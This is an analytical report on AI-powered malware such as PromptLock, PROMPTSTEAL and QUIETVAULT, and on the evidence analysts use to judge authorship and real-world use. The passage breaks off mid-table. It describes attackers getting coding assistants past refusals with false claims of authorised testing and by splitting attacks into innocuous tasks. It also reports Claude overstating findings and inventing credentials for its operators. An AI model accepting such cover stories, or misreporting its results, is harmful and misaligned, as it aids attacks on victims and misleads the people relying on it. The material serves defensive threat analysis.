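A verdict on a sample applies only to that build, and its author may already be working on another. Axios reported that PROMPTFLUX's author kept uploading updated versions to VirusTotal, probably to test them against antivirus products. Turning its self-update function back on might only require removing the comment marks. The infostealer's author could make the theft work by changing one address, but making its AI features useful would take a different design or new code for every technique the model might name. It helps to report how much work a feature still needs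 as well as whether it runs today. PROMPTFLUX's rewriting feature and the infostealer's two technique names both fail the third test, but the infostealer's would need much more work to pass.

HONESTCUE shows how little can separate a harmless test from a dangerous program. One sample prompts Gemini for code that prints a greeting, while others prompt it for code that downloads a file and runs it. The samples request, compile and run the code in the same way, so the author only had to change the prompt. An analyst with only the greeting sample could fairly call it a harmless test, but would be wrong to say that the program was far from dangerous. Google saw small changes across many samples from a single uploader and judged that the author, or a small group, was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

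PROMPTSPY's operator can sometimes change how the malware behaves without a new build. The program contains general instructions for working the phone's screen, and a separate routine supplies the goal. The operator can also send it a new Gemini key or server address, so blocking one key may stop it only for a while. The same file could therefore fail the second test one day and pass it the next. For malware of this kind, a report should give the date of the test along with the hash, and describe what the program can accept from its operator as well as what it did in the laboratory.

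## Who wrote the sample, and why was it uploaded?

Taking a program apart shows what it can do, but often not who wrote it or why a copy is on VirusTotal. To find out, analysts look at details the author left in the file and at the record of who uploaded it and when. PromptLock is a useful test of that evidence because its authors came forward soon after the discovery, so outsiders can compare the early clues with the real answer.

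### PromptLock, from discovery to correction

Anton Cherepanov, a malware researcher at ESET, said in an interview with the company that he reviews new VirusTotal uploads every day for unfamiliar threats and files that antivirus products miss. He found PromptLock on 25 August 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET published its report the next day. In its announcement, ESET listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows. It wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in attacks and believed it was a proof of concept or a work in progress.

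CyberScoop's first article already contained four clues, before anyone at New York University had spoken:

- The feature for destroying data appeared unfinished.
- The sample Bitcoin address for ransom payments appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's anonymous creator.
- ESET had found no sign of the program in its telemetry.
- Someone in the United States had uploaded it.

The Bitcoin address was the strongest clue, because a criminal who ran the program unchanged could not have collected a ransom. The unfinished feature was as consistent with a criminal partway through a project as with a researcher. The absence of PromptLock from ESET's telemetry was weak evidence so soon after the discovery, and the country of upload was weaker still, since anyone with an American internet connection could have uploaded the sample. Together the clues were good evidence that nobody was using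 PromptLock yet, but they didn't establish whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it, and ESET's wording allowed for either.

A team at the university's Tandon School of Engineering wrote the sample. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, said the team had uploaded its prototype during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*. He also said the file had got past all the major antivirus products. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had not clearly marked the upload as academic.

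On 3 September 2025 ESET added a note to its announcement saying that the *Ransomware 3.0* researchers had contacted the company and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and it stood by its claim to have found the first known AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth two days after the announcement, which would be 28 August. ESET may have learned then and corrected the page later, but neither organisation explains the gap.

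Some later accounts made ESET's mistake sound bigger than it was. iTnews reported that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware from malicious actors, which goes further than ESET's announcement. Raz told the site that the episode showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". That overstates how far ESET was deceived, because ESET had publicly doubted from the start that the program was operational, and Cherepanov told his interviewer that it posed no serious threat in its current form. The missing label and the phrase "in the wild", which appeared in the first sentence of CyberScoop's original article, did more to cause the confusion. The OECD's monitor filed the case as a hazard, its category for a credible risk that has not yet caused harm.

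### What the prototype did in the laboratory

*Ransomware 3.0* starts from a computer that an attacker has already broken into. A model then runs the attack in four stages: it surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. The program contains plain-language requests, most of which the model answers with short scripts. The program runs each script, and another call to the model checks whether it worked. If the script failed, the model tries again.

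The team tested this on a Windows computer, a company server and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) standing in for an industrial controller. It built thirty sets of 200 to 500 files, ten sets for each machine, and planted ten sensitive files in each set. It used two open models from OpenAI. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, is the one named in ESET's samples.

| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
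|---|---|---|
| Planted files it identified, all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Planted files it identified, controller only | 38% | 48% |
| Runs that sent files out from the personal computer | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 90% | 100% |
| Runs that read out the contents of sensitive files | 90–100% | 10–40% |

As the last row shows, the larger model often refused to write code that would open private files, but this did not stop the attack. In one run that the team recorded in detail, the model refused to read the files on the server but still encrypted nine of the ten planted ones, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

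The smaller model rarely refused but made more mistakes. It implemented the published cipher correctly in only one of the eight runs where the encryption step succeeded. The team thought an attacker could work around most of the errors, though in rare cases a victim's files might be impossible to recover.

A full run used about 23,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), which would have cost around $0.70 at the commercial prices of the time. No two runs produced identical code, and the team argued that this undermines defences that look for known malicious code. But Cherepanov pointed out that the program requesting the scripts stays the same, so security products can be updated to flag it.

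These results cover the middle of an attack. The team did not model the break-in, the negotiation or the victim's payment. Both models date from August 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### The marks of research and testing

PromptLock's odd Bitcoin address is a common type of clue. In its August 2026 collection, Unit 42 found several such clues among the files that never appeared on its customers' computers. Some are in the file itself, and others come from its submission history, the record of when, how often and by whom it was submitted to a scanning service. VirusTotal doesn't publish uploaders' names, but its paying users can see each submitter's country and a code that stays the same across their uploads.

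The first two columns below follow Unit 42's account. The third gives other explanations that an analyst would have to rule out.

| Mark | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The program contacts its own machine or a private network | A test or demonstration | A criminal's test build, or a server inside a network the attacker already controls |
| Detailed debug logs | A test or demonstration | A model wrote the code, as with the phishing kit COINBAIT |
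| A ransom address that cannot pay out | A demonstration | A placeholder to replace before use, or an attacker who only wants to destroy data |
| Folder names with words such as "research" or "analysis" | A research project | A laboratory's copy of a real attacker's file |
| One upload, from a research body | A research prototype | Researchers passing on a file from a victim |
| Repeated uploads of one file by one organisation in office hours | A security team testing its defences | Staff at a company under attack checking the same file |

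Companies sell software that imitates known attacks so customers can check whether their defences respond. After a security company publicises a new piece of AI malware, these customers and their suppliers upload copies of it, and the number of uploads rises even if no criminal has used it. Unit 42 could recognise many of these uploads because they came from internet addresses belonging to known testing services.

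These uploads show what the uploader was doing, but not who wrote the file. A bank's security team might test its defences with ransomware that a real gang built and used. Similarly, a single upload from a university doesn't show that someone there wrote the file. Marks inside the file are better evidence of who wrote it, although some, such as folder names, can come from someone who handled the file later.

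PromptLock fits the list only partly. Its ransom address was useless, and the team had designed the prototype to log every exchange with the model so that others could reproduce and interpret its results. The clearest mark, an upload from a recognisable research body, was missing because ESET could see only the upload's country.

Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, a later hands-on analysis by another security company, adds the model's size as a clue. The smaller OpenAI model takes up about 13 gigabytes, which Splunk thought impractical for an attacker to download onto a victim's machine. This clue is weak because an attacker could keep the model on a separate server, as Cherepanov had already noted and as the university team did. Splunk also knew by then that the program was academic, which makes hints easier to spot.

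The strength of a clue depends on how much more often it occurs in research code than in criminal code. Suppose one in five research ransomware prototypes uses a ransom address that cannot pay out, but only one in a hundred criminal builds does. The clue is then twenty times as common in research code. An analyst who began with even odds would end at twenty to one, or about 95%, in favour of research. One who began by thinking a criminal author four times as likely would end at five to one, or about 83%.

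Now suppose that 60% of research prototypes contact a local address, as do 40% of criminal builds, since criminals test their programs too. That clue would raise the first analyst's estimate that the sample is research only from 50% to 60%. These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Counting clues can also mislead. Local addresses and debug logs both come from testing, so an analyst who has seen one learns little from the other.

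### HONESTCUE and its single uploader

HONESTCUE, the program that asks Gemini for code and runs the reply in memory, has a longer submission history. In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not linked the samples to any known group. A single uploader had submitted many slightly different versions, and Google thought the aim might have been to see which ones antivirus products caught. The author had also used Discord, a chat service, to test delivery of the final program, which Google took as a sign of limited skill. Google judged HONESTCUE to be a proof of concept because of its consistent design and the step-by-step changes between versions.

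The upload history is good evidence that the uploader is the author, because a victim or a passing researcher would usually have one version of the program, not a series showing its development. It is much weaker evidence of the author's intent. The university team also uploaded its work to VirusTotal while testing it, and learned that antivirus products missed it. Criminals and doctoral students can leave the same kind of record because both want to know whether antivirus products detect their programs.

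Researchers wrote PromptLock to demonstrate a technique and publish a paper, and they had no plan to attack anyone with it. Google applied the term "proof of concept" to HONESTCUE and treated its author as an adversary whose tool was unfinished. If Google is right, HONESTCUE could become operational with a few more versions. But Google published no direct evidence of the author's intentions. Several versions of HONESTCUE download and run a second program, which would suit an attacker or a professional tester with a client's permission.

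Rubrik, a data security company, may have examined the same program independently. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* describes an unnamed program whose request to Gemini closely matches one that Google published for HONESTCUE. Rubrik judged the program to be still in development because it contained a reference to a .pdb file, which a compiler produces to help programmers find errors. Google reached the same conclusion, but if both companies had the same samples, Rubrik's report adds a second opinion on one author's work and doesn't show that the program was found a second time.

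The .pdb clue is also unreliable. Unit 42 found seven builds of the FunkSec ransomware on customers' computers, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025. Their .pdb names included "Dev", even though the files had left the developer's machine. A .pdb reference shows that the author didn't clean up the file before sharing it, and many working criminals don't.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes HONESTCUE differently. It says the program prompts Gemini for ways to disguise code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, so that the program can modify itself. That sounds more like PROMPTFLUX. The February account is the better guide because Google published the program's actual prompts with it, and they are for code in C#, not VBScript.

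A VirusTotal submission history covers only files that someone chose to upload. Careful attackers have good reason to test elsewhere, because VirusTotal shares uploads with security companies that will try to block them. The authors whom analysts catch testing there are therefore likely to be researchers, beginners or people who don't mind being found, and their work is a poor sample of what skilled attackers are building.

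### MalTerminal and the files beside it

SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research group, found MalTerminal while searching for files that contained account keys and instructions to AI models. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that most of the 7,000 or more files with keys were harmless programs whose developers had exposed their keys by mistake. Much of what looks like AI malware in this kind of search is security work. For example, the search for instructions also turned up a penetration-testing assistant and a tool for measuring how well AI performs in authorised attacks.

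The best clues about MalTerminal came from related files. Several scripts did the same job as the Windows program, letting the user choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, and some had names beginning with "test". The suite also included FalconShield, a tool that uses a GPT model to judge whether code is malicious and can have it write an analysis report. According to The Hacker News, SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal and said it might be a proof of concept or a tool for red teams, the professional testers who imitate attackers.

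MalTerminal's menu is a better clue to its purpose than the file names. Malware running on a victim's computer has no need for a menu that lets the user choose an attack. MalTerminal was therefore probably meant for someone who already knew what it was, such as a researcher giving a demonstration or a tester preparing an exercise. A criminal could also use a menu like this to generate malicious code on their own machine and send only that code to victims. MalTerminal would then never appear in victims' telemetry, so its absence there would be weak evidence against criminal use.

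FalconShield makes research the more likely explanation, since people who study attacks often build the matching defence. It isn't conclusive, because criminals also check their own code against scanners, so SentinelLABS's cautious wording fits this evidence better than Recorded Future's "almost certainly" non-hostile. The program's age also slightly supports the research explanation. If its author wrote it before November 2023, as the retired OpenAI address suggests, nearly two years passed before SentinelLABS presented it, with no known victim.

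### False cover and borrowed code

Attackers already pretend to be researchers. When APT31 used HexStrike against American targets, it told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out the tool, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report. An attacker could also plant that cover story in a file to mislead analysts.

Some clues are much easier to fake than others. Anyone can name a script "test" or put it in a folder called "research" without affecting how the program works, and uploading a file through another country is nearly as easy. But a criminal who puts in a dead ransom address as a disguise gives up the money, and one who points the program at a local test server gives up any stolen data and control of the program. A dead address or a local server therefore deserves more weight, though only as evidence about the build that contains it.

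Code written for research can also end up with an attacker. The university team wrote that it had released no usable ransomware samples. According to CyberScoop, it also withheld scripts and other material from the public because it feared that attackers would use them. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program won't work outside the laboratory. Yet the team had put working files on VirusTotal, where outside researchers found them.

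Splunk then redirected one of the samples to its own model server and watched it send its requests. Replies were slow, so Splunk's researchers had to submit the remaining requests by hand, and the encryption script needed minor changes before it worked. The claim that the program won't run outside the laboratory is therefore true of the unmodified file, but this limitation offers little protection against a capable attacker who has a copy.

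Attackers have already used legitimate testing tools against real targets. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report, the suspected China-linked group that used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm also used Strix, a testing framework in which several AI agents find and confirm weaknesses. Knowing who wrote those tools would not have helped the firm. Similarly, if a copy of PromptLock turned up on a hospital's computers with a working server and a new Bitcoin address, its university origin would no longer be a reason to treat it as an experiment.

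## What shows that a tool was used against a victim?

If analysts found PromptLock on a hospital's computers, they could call it an attack without knowing who wrote it. They seldom have such direct evidence. More often they have a suspicious attachment, a server address or a record from one customer's machine, and they have to judge from that whether an attacker aimed the tool at a real target that had not consented.

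### Five kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

Lures are the weakest kind of evidence. A file name, an icon or a fake web page shows whom the author hoped to fool, but an author can prepare a lure and never send it. Some PROMPTFLUX files had names that suggested an installer for screen-recording software. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the names were typical of financially motivated criminals, yet judged that nobody was using PROMPTFLUX in attacks. Penetration testers also need convincing lures. A lure becomes much better evidence once a real person reports receiving it.

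A live command-and-control server shows that somebody is running the attacker's end of the tool, but testers run such servers too, and some of the machines that contact them belong to researchers studying the malware. The server's contents are more revealing. Rapid7, a security company, followed an alert from a customer's machine to a server where the operator was preparing malware and tracking its delivery, with help from generative AI. It also matters who owns the server. An attacker who controls malware from a hacked website has already broken into somebody's property, which a researcher has strong reasons not to do.

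A detection on a customer's machine shows that the file reached a real computer, but not that it ran or stole anything. If an attacker sent the file, this was operational use even if the security product blocked it. The analyst first has to rule out that customers were testing their own defences.

Forensic recovery from a breached network can show which program ran, when it ran and what the intruder did next, so it offers the best chance of learning what the AI component did during an attack. But it covers one victim at a time, and attackers may have destroyed part of the record. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes state-backed groups and nearly all the major ransomware gangs tampering with evidence, for instance by deleting logs. Investigators also withhold names and dates to protect their clients, so outsiders can rarely check their accounts.

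Confirmation by a victim or a government is the strongest evidence of use. A victim can confirm that it never agreed to a test, which investigators can't learn from files or servers. But victims can't confirm what they haven't noticed, and they may know little about the AI. A ministry might know that documents left its network but not how the program chose them. For judging whether the AI made a difference, a good forensic report is more useful than an official statement.

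### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

In the best-documented case of malware calling an AI model during an attack, the evidence starts with emails that people received. On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious messages to executive government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders posed as ministry officials and used an email account they had taken over. Each message carried a ZIP archive with a Ukrainian name meaning "Attachment.pdf". SSSCIP describes a file inside with a similar name and the extension .pif, an old Windows file type that runs as a program. A recipient who opened it expecting a PDF would have started the malware.

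CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the original alert, followed on 17 July. LAMEHUG is CERT-UA's name for PROMPTSTEAL. Security Affairs' *LameHug* adds that the team found two variants that sent out stolen data in different ways. The attackers ran the operation from compromised legitimate servers.

Government staff received the emails, and the mailbox and servers were used without their owners' permission. These facts establish operational use even before anyone examines the code, because a researcher's demonstration would not involve either.

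Once running, the program used the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to send requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One request was for commands to record the computer's hardware, running programs and network details in a text file. Another was for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from three of the user's folders into one place. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the attackers had probably stolen the account tokens they used for the model.

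Google dated its discovery to June 2025, a month before the reports reached CERT-UA. It also described a different disguise, an image-generation program that prompted the user for picture ideas while requesting commands in the background, so the attackers had probably tried more than one approach. Google later saw new samples with better-disguised code and a changed method of command and control. These changes suggest more than a single trial, but they don't prove that there were several attacks.

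There is less public evidence of what the attackers gained. SSSCIP describes what the program looks for but doesn't report how many recipients opened it or which documents, if any, it stole. Google refers to "live operations" but doesn't give the number of victims. Operational use requires only a real target, so the label still applies, but it doesn't prove that the attackers stole anything.

### How firm is the link to APT28?

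Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28 with moderate confidence but did not publish its reasons. Analysts usually make such links by matching servers, code or working habits to earlier attacks. CERT-UA may have done this privately, but the details it released would fit many groups, because both criminals and spies send phishing emails from hijacked accounts and several Russian services would want documents from Ukrainian ministries.

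Google Threat Intelligence Group also named APT28, without giving reasons or a confidence level. If Google reached that judgement from its own data, it is a valuable second opinion. The June date suggests Google had such data, but it published its report almost four months after CERT-UA's alert and cited the Ukrainian name for the malware, so its analysts knew of CERT-UA's conclusion.

MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) confirms that LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL are the same malware and attributes it to APT28, but omits the qualification of moderate confidence. The entry draws on earlier reports, so it adds no independent evidence. A reader who found APT28 named in all three sources might think the attribution is better supported than it is.

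Even if another group sent the emails, PROMPTSTEAL would still be malware that somebody used against a government. The attribution matters more to forecasters who want to know which states are trying malware that calls AI models while it runs.

### Did PROMPTSTEAL need a model?

With fixed commands, PROMPTSTEAL would have worked without a connection to Hugging Face or a stolen token. The program never checked the model's reply before running it, so fixed commands would also have avoided the risk of a wrong answer.

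Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes IBM's X-Force threat intelligence team as arguing that attackers could adapt their tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, and that LameHug might be harder for security software to detect.

The argument about adaptation doesn't apply to PROMPTSTEAL, because its prompts were fixed text inside the program. An attacker who wanted something other than documents and system details would have had to send a new version. The argument about detection is stronger, because a scanner can't find known malicious commands in a file that doesn't contain them. But defenders can search for the prompts instead, and a ministry computer's connection to Hugging Face may also attract attention.

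Google did not publish a comparison of how often security products catch PROMPTSTEAL and how often they catch an otherwise identical program with fixed commands. The later samples give a hint about what the attackers valued, because the changes Google lists are to the code's disguise and its command and control, and neither concerns the model. The attackers evidently thought the program was worth keeping, but it is unclear whether they thought the same of its AI part. They may have included a model partly to learn how that worked.

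### How often QUIETVAULT's AI step worked

Researchers have much better numbers for QUIETVAULT. In August 2025, attackers gained the ability to publish new versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, and hid QUIETVAULT in several of them. When developers installed those versions, the malware copied access tokens and other secrets from their machines and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

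That choice made the evidence public, so researchers could count victims without relying on telemetry. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Wiz also contacted over 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known they were affected, so analysts who waited for victims to come forward would have missed most of them.

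For its AI step, QUIETVAULT checked whether the developer had installed the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, and asked any assistant it found to list files that might contain secrets. Three things had to go right:

- The machine needed an AI assistant that was installed, logged in and working.
- The assistant had to accept the task. Almost a quarter of the requests to Claude ended in refusal, and Gemini refused less often.
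- The search had to cover the right places. Default restrictions stopped almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts, and many searches on all the assistants returned only harmless files belonging to Nx.

The attackers rewrote the request in the middle of the campaign, so they were experimenting during a live attack. One version told the assistant that it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

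GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for passwords and keys exposed in code, made a separate count.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with an AI assistant installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Result of the AI step | Took files in under a quarter of cases | Produced the requested list on 95 of 366 targeted systems |
| Secrets exposed in the first wave | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
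| Valid secrets in files taken by the AI step | Under 100 | Not reported |

Both companies' figures come to roughly a quarter, but probably of different groups. GitGuardian's 95 out of 366 is 26% of the machines where the malware tried to use an assistant. If those machines are the third of compromised systems that had an assistant, as seems likely from the numbers, the attempt worked on about 9% of all compromised systems. Wiz had data on more than a thousand users and saw leaked files in 250 cases, so its "under a quarter" seems to refer to all victims. The companies also used different samples, and GitGuardian published its count while the attack was still going on.

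The share of secrets is the better measure of whether the AI mattered. By Wiz's figures, the AI step accounts for fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 valid secrets stolen in the attack, or less than one in twenty. Some of those secrets opened accounts on large cloud platforms, where an attacker can do a lot of damage with one key. But the attackers did the most visible further harm with GitHub tokens that the ordinary code had stolen, which they used to make private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories.

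The figures apply to the assistants of August 2025. Later models may search better or refuse more often, so a similar attack now could have a very different success rate.

Google describes an attack that Mandiant investigated at one company. An employee opened a code editor, which updated its Nx plugin and ran QUIETVAULT. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token. In less than 72 hours, an intruder that Google tracks as UNC6426 had full administrator rights in the company's cloud systems. The intruder copied stored files, shut down production servers and made internal code public.

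This is forensic evidence that malware called an AI model on a victim's machine during a damaging attack. Google gives two accounts of what the AI contributed. In the main text, it writes that QUIETVAULT used the assistant "to attempt" a search, but in the accompanying timeline, it writes that the malware obtained the keys "using AI that assisted with identifying files of interest". The main text is safer to rely on, because Wiz's examination of the malware shows that its ordinary code took the tokens directly. The breach could have happened the same way even if the employee had never installed an AI assistant.

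### PROMPTSPY, from ESET's first report to Google's

On 19 February 2026, ESET (2026) announced PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor that uses Gemini to decide which part of the screen to tap. ESET had not seen it in its telemetry and said it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also called the activity a campaign, apparently run for money and aimed mainly at people in Argentina. The app was named MorganArg, and its icon resembled the bank Morgan Chase's branding.

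All four samples of the program that installs PROMPTSPY came from a single web address, according to VirusTotal data cited on ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity. The site was offline by the time ESET investigated, but because it had existed, ESET said it could not rule out use in the wild. Someone who only wants to show that a technique works has little need for a fake bank and a download page, so criminal intent is likely, but the site doesn't show that anyone installed the app.

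In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a deeper analysis that mainly revised the account of what PROMPTSPY can do. ESET had described the AI as a minor part of the program, used to keep the app pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, with a model and prompt that could not be changed. Because a separate routine supplies the goal, Google concluded that the developers had probably intended the prompt for many kinds of task. The two findings are compatible because ESET was describing the prompt's text, while Google was describing how the program uses it.

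Google added little about whether PROMPTSPY had reached anyone. It disabled the assets connected with the activity, but named no victims and gave no count. It also reported finding no app containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play, the official Android app store. That doesn't show whether the malware was used, because ESET had already said that PROMPTSPY spread through its own website and had never been on Google Play. Google's account refers throughout to a victim, but only to explain what the malware does to a phone.

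Incident lists can mislead readers about whether malware has been used against victims. OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026), an entry marked as AI-generated, states that the malware's use "leads directly to harm", then calls it a proof of concept with limited evidence of deployment. Only the second statement fits what ESET and Google found. It is fair to say that somebody prepared PROMPTSPY for use against the public, but that use remains unconfirmed.

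### Why one vendor's silence proves little

Neither PromptLock nor PROMPTSPY appeared in ESET's telemetry. PromptLock was a research prototype, but PROMPTSPY's absence doesn't show that it is one too, because a vendor's customers may be a small part of the population an attacker is targeting.

If a security vendor detects no infections, that is fairly good evidence against a large campaign but poor evidence against a small one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor's product is on 1% of the phones in a country and an attacker infects 50 phones at random. The chance that none of them has the product is 0.99^50, or about 61%. An analyst who began with even odds between "never used" and "used on 50 phones" should therefore be only about 62% confident in "never used". If the attacker had infected 300 phones, the chance that none had the product would be about 5%, and an analyst who began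 with even odds should be about 95% confident that no campaign of that size took place.

Real attacks are less favourable to the vendor than this. People who install security software may be less likely to download a banking app from an unknown website. Targeted attackers choose a handful of people and may check which security products they use. A search by hash will also miss a slightly different build.

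A vendor can also miss an attack because its customers use a different type of machine. GitGuardian found that 85% of the systems compromised by QUIETVAULT were running macOS, so a vendor whose customers mostly use Windows could have seen almost nothing of an attack that exposed more than a thousand developers. The absence of a tool from telemetry is stronger evidence that it wasn't used when several vendors with different customers report that absence, and when each says how many relevant devices it monitors and for how long.

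### CLOSEDQUORUM and the missing keys

There is even less evidence that CLOSEDQUORUM has been used. The program steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Fetterman. It can consult up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and carries out whichever action gets the most votes. Cisco Talos had no confirmation that anyone had deployed it. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) adds that Talos could not determine who had made the program.

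Traces in the file led Talos to posts from as early as 2025 on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. The posts are evidence of motive and make it much less likely that the program was a research project. They aren't evidence of use, since a criminal can write a program and never finish or release it.

The public version contained placeholders instead of account keys for the AI models, and a dummy address for receiving data, so Talos never saw the whole system run. It worked out the voting process by reading the code, and development builds showed that the author could insert real keys when producing a copy. Talos's description of the program as fully autonomous is therefore based on its design. How well four models would direct a real theft is still unknown.

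The author may have left the placeholders in because the release was a demonstration, or because each user was meant to build a copy with their own keys. In the second case, any copy that reached a victim would have a different hash from the public file, so searching telemetry for the public file would find none of the victims. Defenders would need to search for features that all the builds share.

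Working copies would also have to send requests to the AI providers. A provider that recognised the voting requests could check whether any account had ever sent them, and whether the descriptions of the infected computers suggested a test machine or a stranger's laptop.

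## What do AI companies' logs and attackers' own machines add?

An AI provider could spot CLOSEDQUORUM because the malware would contact the models. In many other attacks, the attacker uses AI directly and the malware contacts no model. Someone planning a break-in might ask a chatbot to name a defence company's buyers, translate an email into Ukrainian, or repair a script that sorts stolen passwords. The victim then sees an email or a login that looks like any other. Even when a model runs the whole intrusion, it may leave only the traces of standard tools.

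AI companies' logs can show attackers' use of AI, and coding agents save similar logs on the computer where they run, which may be the attacker's own. But people ask for things they never use, so a request alone doesn't show operational use. An analyst has to work out who typed the prompt, since accounts can be false or stolen, and then match the prompt to something outside the conversation, such as an email that arrived or a file that went missing.

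### From Gemini prompts to phishing emails

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had begun to see "direct and indirect links" between misuse of Gemini and real attacks. Its clearest direct link involves UNC6418, a group Google has not tied to any country. UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

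The link is looser for Temp.HEX, a China-based group. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign.

UNC6418's case is stronger because the accounts it researched with Gemini matched accounts it targeted with phishing emails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spy interested in Ukrainian defence could choose from 2,000 accounts and sends phishing emails to 200 of them. If the Gemini research had nothing to do with the campaign, the chance that five researched accounts would all be among the 200 is about one in 100,000. A match between "people in Pakistan" and "similar people in Pakistan" is much less surprising, because a Chinese espionage group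 might well target people in Pakistan anyway.

Even for UNC6418, the match doesn't show that Gemini made a difference. Google does not report what the model returned, and the group might have found the addresses with a search engine. The prompts still count as operational use of AI because they were part of preparing a real attack.

Other cases in the same report stop short of an attack. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. Google noted that this closely resembles ordinary professional research. Google also found people asking Gemini for propaganda articles and images, but had not found the results in circulation. An analyst who counted every suspicious account as an attack would treat these cases the same as UNC6418.

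### Anthropic's espionage case

A provider can see much more when the model carries out the intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

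The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic validated "a handful" of successful intrusions but does not say how. It also notified affected organisations, which could have checked their own systems.

The most quoted figure in Anthropic's report is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. The report doesn't define a unit of work, and its worked examples give a different ratio. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges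 are paired, and likewise the high ends, people account for only about 3 to 5% of the time. But people also chose the targets, approved the exploitation and decided which data to take, so the 80 to 90% figure is a fair description of who did the labour but a poor guide to who made the decisions.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025. The logs contain Claude's own reports of success, so a count of break-ins taken from those reports would probably be too high. The handful of break-ins that Anthropic validated is a better figure.

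Critics complained that Anthropic's GTG-1002 report gave no technical evidence. Incident response companies usually list the internet addresses, domains and file hashes they connect to an attacker, so that other defenders can search for them. The report contains none of these and no sample commands, so outsiders could not look for the same group in their own records or test the claim that it worked for the Chinese state.

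Anthropic's report partly explains why it doesn't list technical indicators such as file hashes and IP addresses. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, so hashes of those tools would also match copies on legitimate testers' machines. Anthropic also said it had passed information to the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. But the IP addresses the attackers connected from would have been useful to others.

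The complaint matters most for the attribution and the number of intrusions, which readers have to take on trust. It matters less for the claim that somebody used Claude this way, because Anthropic holds the logs. On the Admiralty scale, an analyst might rate that claim B2 ("probably true") and the link to the Chinese state B3 ("possibly true").

### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It partly answers the complaint, because several of its cases include addresses, domains or malware names. In one case, Russian-speaking spies took over companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft had reported on that method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch, so outsiders could compare an account from a provider's logs with one from a company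 that sees the attack from elsewhere.

The table gives the GTG-1002 case and the new cases for which Anthropic counted targets.

| Group | Who Anthropic thinks it is | Targets | Access described |
|---|---|---|---|
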